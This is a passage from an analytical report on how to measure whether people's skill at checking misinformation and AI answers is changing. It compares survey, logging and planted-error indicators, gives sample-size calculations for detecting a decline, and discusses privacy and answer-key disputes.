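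### Britain's goal for 2029

The UK Government's *A Safe, Informed Digital Nation* (2026) is a three-year plan for media literacy. One of its goals for 2029 is for more people to "confidently recognise misinformation" and be able to find reliable sources. The plan gives no starting figure or target, so a rise of one percentage point could count as success.

The word "confidently" is also a problem, because Truth Quest found almost no relationship between confidence and skill. The plan notes that people who feel confident about spotting misinformation can struggle to recognise a fake profile. Yet its evidence for a training course taken by about 800 council staff is that almost all respondents felt more able to deal with misleading information afterwards.

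Two of the plan's 27 actions deal most directly with measurement. One was to commission a review of the evidence, and the other encourages government departments and other organisations to evaluate their projects with an Ofcom toolkit "where appropriate". The government will publish progress updates, but an organisation could do everything the plan asks without testing whether anyone had become better at checking.

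In their evidence review, *False and Misleading Information*, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no standard framework for measurement and many small studies. They add that AI content tailored to one person is particularly hard to monitor. Private chatbot answers present this difficulty.

*Mid-term Evaluation of Ofcom's Three-year Media Literacy Strategy 2024-2027* (Barratt, 2026), an independent evaluation that Ofcom commissioned, reports that Ofcom has made good progress on understanding and measuring media literacy. But there is little evidence so far that online platforms evaluate the help they give users. Google Search, TikTok, Pinterest and others volunteered to assess themselves against Ofcom's principles, but their assessments mostly describe activities and include little about the effect on users. Ofcom can't force them to do more.

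Barratt supports a plan to monitor online services through behavioural research that doesn't depend on the platforms. This research could become a useful indicator if Ofcom keeps the method the same each year, since the 2025 redesign of its main survey has already interrupted one trend.

### What a developer can count

AI developers can observe behaviour that surveys can't. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* records whether users do things such as question Claude's reasoning. The *Anthropic Education Report* on the index covers 9,830 conversations from January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or code, users gave it more detailed instructions but evaluated the result less. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations, and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context.

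Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* says the data show correlation, not causation. Some users may have tested code or reread documents outside the chat, where Anthropic couldn't see them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* describes the findings as a baseline for studying changes over time. Repeating the study every year would be valuable if the company labelled conversations the same way each time.

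A change in what people use AI for could also produce a false trend. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually taken on a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations with Claude. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little of this risk. If software development's share grew to 60%, the overall rate would fall by about a third, even if conversations about health or relationships stayed the same. To rule out this effect, a developer would need to publish separate figures for each kind of question.

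### Six candidates compared

The costs in this table are rough judgements, relative to one another.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Cost | Main flaw | How people could game or misread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated discernment test with anchor items | How well people tell true claims from false ones | A regulator, statistics office or university | Medium | Anchors get easier or harder as the news changes | Test-takers ask a chatbot, and the score rises |
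| Unaided performance after AI is withdrawn | What people can still do alone | Employers, hospitals, universities | Medium to high | People may rarely need to work alone | Staff practise before a test they know is coming |
| Logged source-opening on consequential questions | How often people look at evidence when an error could hurt them | Search and AI companies, or researchers with volunteers | Low for companies, high for outsiders | Opening a page isn't the same as checking a claim | A company shortens its answers to get more clicks |
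| Catch rate for errors planted in a consented study | The share of known errors that people notice | The research team | High | Volunteers know that errors are coming | Researchers plant obvious errors, and the rate looks high |
| Time until public errors are corrected | How fast institutions respond | Fact-checkers, publishers, incident databases | Low to medium | It leaves out errors that nobody finds | Institutions correct only the easy errors |
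| Institutional load | Claims arriving for each one that staff can check | Journals, courts, regulators, fact-checkers | Low | It doesn't show how many errors get through | A limit on submissions looks like spare capacity |

The catch rate for planted errors measures verification capacity most directly, because it covers every step from deciding to check to finding the mistake. The other indicators each cover only some of these steps, but several are cheaper and could be measured every month.

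Clicks on sources are especially easy to misinterpret. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that citations alone don't give users access to the basis of an answer, because users also need a practical way to inspect, interpret and contest it. If a company started quoting the relevant passage under each answer, readers could check more claims while clicking on fewer sources.

The average time to correct an error can fall because institutions have stopped correcting the difficult ones. Suppose institutions fix 60 of 100 public errors in two days and the other 40, which are harder, in 30 days, an average of about 13 days. If they later give up on those 40, the average drops to two days. The share of known errors corrected within 30 days is a better statistic because it would show the decline, falling from 100% to 60%.

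Figures on unaided performance can become misleading when they are repeated. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a drop like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study as a detection rate "6% lower". In the Polish study, the rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about 21%.

### A test that could detect a three-point fall

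Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the share of adults who judge a claim correctly has fallen from 60%, the average score in Truth Quest, to 57%. It tests a different random sample of people in each wave. The number of people needed per wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.57. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4851 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,200 people.

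Real samples are less precise than perfectly random ones, partly because researchers must give extra weight to groups that seldom take part. The design effect is the factor by which this loss of precision increases the number of people needed. With a design effect of 1.5, each wave needs about 6,300 people.

Detecting a smaller fall, of 1.5 points, would take about 25,000 people per wave. Within a subgroup that made up a quarter of the 6,300 people, such as one age band, a fall would have to be at least about six points to be detected reliably.

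The formula applies to a single question, or to the share of people who pass a test. An average over many questions varies less from person to person, so it needs a smaller sample. If each person judged 20 claims and scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 400 people per wave would be enough before allowing for the design effect. The larger sample is still useful because analysts need precise results for each anchor item to see whether any has drifted.

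The test might contain 24 claims taken from AI answers, half of them true. Twelve would be anchors, and the other 12 would come from current systems. The regulator would have to keep the anchors secret, because otherwise schools could teach them and developers could train models on them.

The test would also have to prevent people from using AI during the part that measures unaided skill. Otherwise scores could rise because more people were pasting the questions into a chatbot. Supervising everyone would be expensive, but testing a few hundred people in person would show how much the online scores were inflated.

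A quarter of the sample, about 1,600 people, could also use the web to check current AI answers on important subjects such as medicines and benefits. That is enough people to detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 40% to 34%, again with 80% power and a design effect of 1.5. With their permission, software would record which pages they opened. The 2029 PISA test will include a similar task for 15-year-olds, but in a simulated browser.

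### Decline, adaptation or neither

The regulator should say how it will interpret the results before collecting them, because almost any pattern can look like a decline afterwards. In these invented examples, the anchors show whether skill has changed, and the open-web task shows whether people still catch the errors that now reach them.

| Unaided score on anchors | Consequential errors caught with the web open | Interpretation |
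|---|---|---|
| 60% → 57% | 40% → 34% | Decline, at least partly from lost skill |
| 60% → 60% | 40% → 34% | Decline, from harder errors or less effort |
| 60% → 57% | 40% → 40% | Adaptation: people do worse alone but make up for it with outside evidence |
| 60% → 60% | 40% → 40%, with fewer trivial answers checked | Adaptation: people save their effort for answers that matter |
| 60% → 58.5% | 40% → 39% | Neither: chance could explain both changes |

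In the last row, the margin of error for the change in the unaided score is about 2.1 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 0.6. The regulator therefore couldn't announce a decline or rule out a three-point fall.

A rise in general suspicion would also count as neither a decline nor an improvement if d′ stayed the same. The same applies to a change that appears only when the survey method changes, or only in one or two anchors that have been in the news.

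Adaptation can still be harmful, because people who check well with the web open but poorly without it depend on reaching good sources, and ordinary search results may become harder to trust. The Safety Report also warns policymakers that a short-term adjustment to a new tool can be hard to distinguish from a lasting shift. The regulator would therefore need at least three waves of data before calling a decline persistent.

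### Is it ethical to plant errors?

Hümmer and colleagues recommended giving people faulty AI solutions to see whether they notice. A more realistic version would run for months inside an assistant that people already use. Suppose 500 volunteers agree to receive some wrong answers, and each gets four planted errors over three months, for a total of 2,000. Some people are more careful than others, so one person's four results would tend to be similar, and the 2,000 results might give only as much information as about 1,250 independent ones. If people caught 12% of the errors, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

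Volunteers who know that errors are coming will probably check more than usual, at least at first. A long study gives them time to forget, and researchers can compare the first weeks with the last. Researchers should also count how often volunteers report a correct answer as wrong, to avoid mistaking general suspicion for skill at finding errors.

The main ethical objection to planting errors is that correcting them afterwards may not undo the harm. Baird and colleagues describe the "continued influence effect", in which a false claim keeps shaping people's beliefs and behaviour even after they accept that it was false. *The Generative AI Paradox* calls for ethical review and consenting participants in research of this kind. But a volunteer might repeat an error to a relative who never agreed to take part, so the planted errors have to be ones that would do little harm if they spread.

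This limits what the study can measure. Researchers could plant a wrong opening date for a bridge, but not a wrong dose of a child's medicine. People have little reason to check when a bridge opened, so the share of such errors they catch would be weak evidence of how carefully they check medical answers.

Studying errors that AI systems make anyway would avoid this problem. Volunteers would share their ordinary AI conversations, and experts would check a sample. If 4% of answers were wrong, the experts would have to check about 10,000 answers to find 400 errors. They would also have to warn volunteers about dangerous errors immediately, before seeing whether the volunteers would have noticed them. For medical questions, a laboratory task about an imaginary patient is probably the safest compromise, although people may be less careful when the patient isn't real.

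### Who can see the data

The companies that run search engines and chatbots could immediately start measuring how often people open sources, but outsiders have been losing access to platform data. Baird and colleagues call researchers' access a critical bottleneck and say the evidence suggests this access has worsened. The experts they consulted said that Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, doesn't work as well as the original. Some scholars accuse platforms of "privacy washing", or using privacy as an excuse to hide how their systems work.

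Collecting this data also raises a privacy problem. Checking matters most for questions about illness, debt, pregnancy and trouble with the law, which are also the questions people least want a stranger to read. Lai and colleagues point out that studying people who diagnose themselves with AI would require AI companies and health services to connect usage with medical outcomes. The linked records would be very useful for research, but a leak would seriously harm the people in them.

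Researchers don't need to see conversations to measure how often people open sources. Software on the user's device could sort each question into a broad category, record whether the person opened a source, and send researchers only weekly totals. Studies by Pew and by Agarwal and Sen have already shown that researchers can recruit people to share browsing data without a search company's help. Volunteers may be less concerned about privacy or more interested in technology than other people, but the trend can still be informative if researchers recruit them in the same way each year.

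Relying on developers alone for these figures would be risky even if they were honest, because a company can stop publishing a figure when it becomes embarrassing or when the team that produced it moves on. To its credit, Anthropic published a finding that its users check polished work less. Publication would be more likely to continue if the law required companies to report a few agreed totals and an outside auditor checked them.

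### Who decides what is true

Each of the tests needs an answer key. Surveys often avoid this problem by asking people whether they have seen misinformation, but as GLA City Intelligence's *Mis/disinformation review* (2026) points out, they then mostly record what people *believe* is false. In 2024, 43% of Londoners said they had come across misinformation in the previous four weeks, though some of what they counted as misinformation was presumably true.

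When a government decides which answers on a test are correct, people may suspect it of testing loyalty. *The dangers of policing misinformation* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, objects that the review by Baird and colleagues treats contested opinions as false information, such as doubts about whether biological males should compete in women's sports. Lord Young, who wrote the column, runs the Free Speech Union, a campaign group that published *The Government has commissioned a dystopian instruction manual* (2026) in support. The review's executive summary doesn't mention those opinions, and the review warns that false information can be hard to separate from legitimate opinion and that aggressive moderation could suppress dissent. But the column identifies a real danger for an indicator, because if the test includes political opinions, a falling score may show only that more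 people disagree with whoever wrote the test.

Test designers can reduce this danger by choosing claims that a document or measurement settles, such as the recommended dose of a medicine or the deadline for a tax return. People with different politics could review the claims and drop any they dispute. The designers could also ask whether a cited page supports an AI's statement, which is easier to agree on than whether the statement is true. After retiring a claim, they should publish it with the evidence for their answer.

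These precautions leave out many of the claims people argue about most, so the results would show only how well people check settled facts. Even settled facts can change. A medicine's recommended dose may be different five years later, and a person who gives the current dose would lose a mark unless somebody had updated the answer key.
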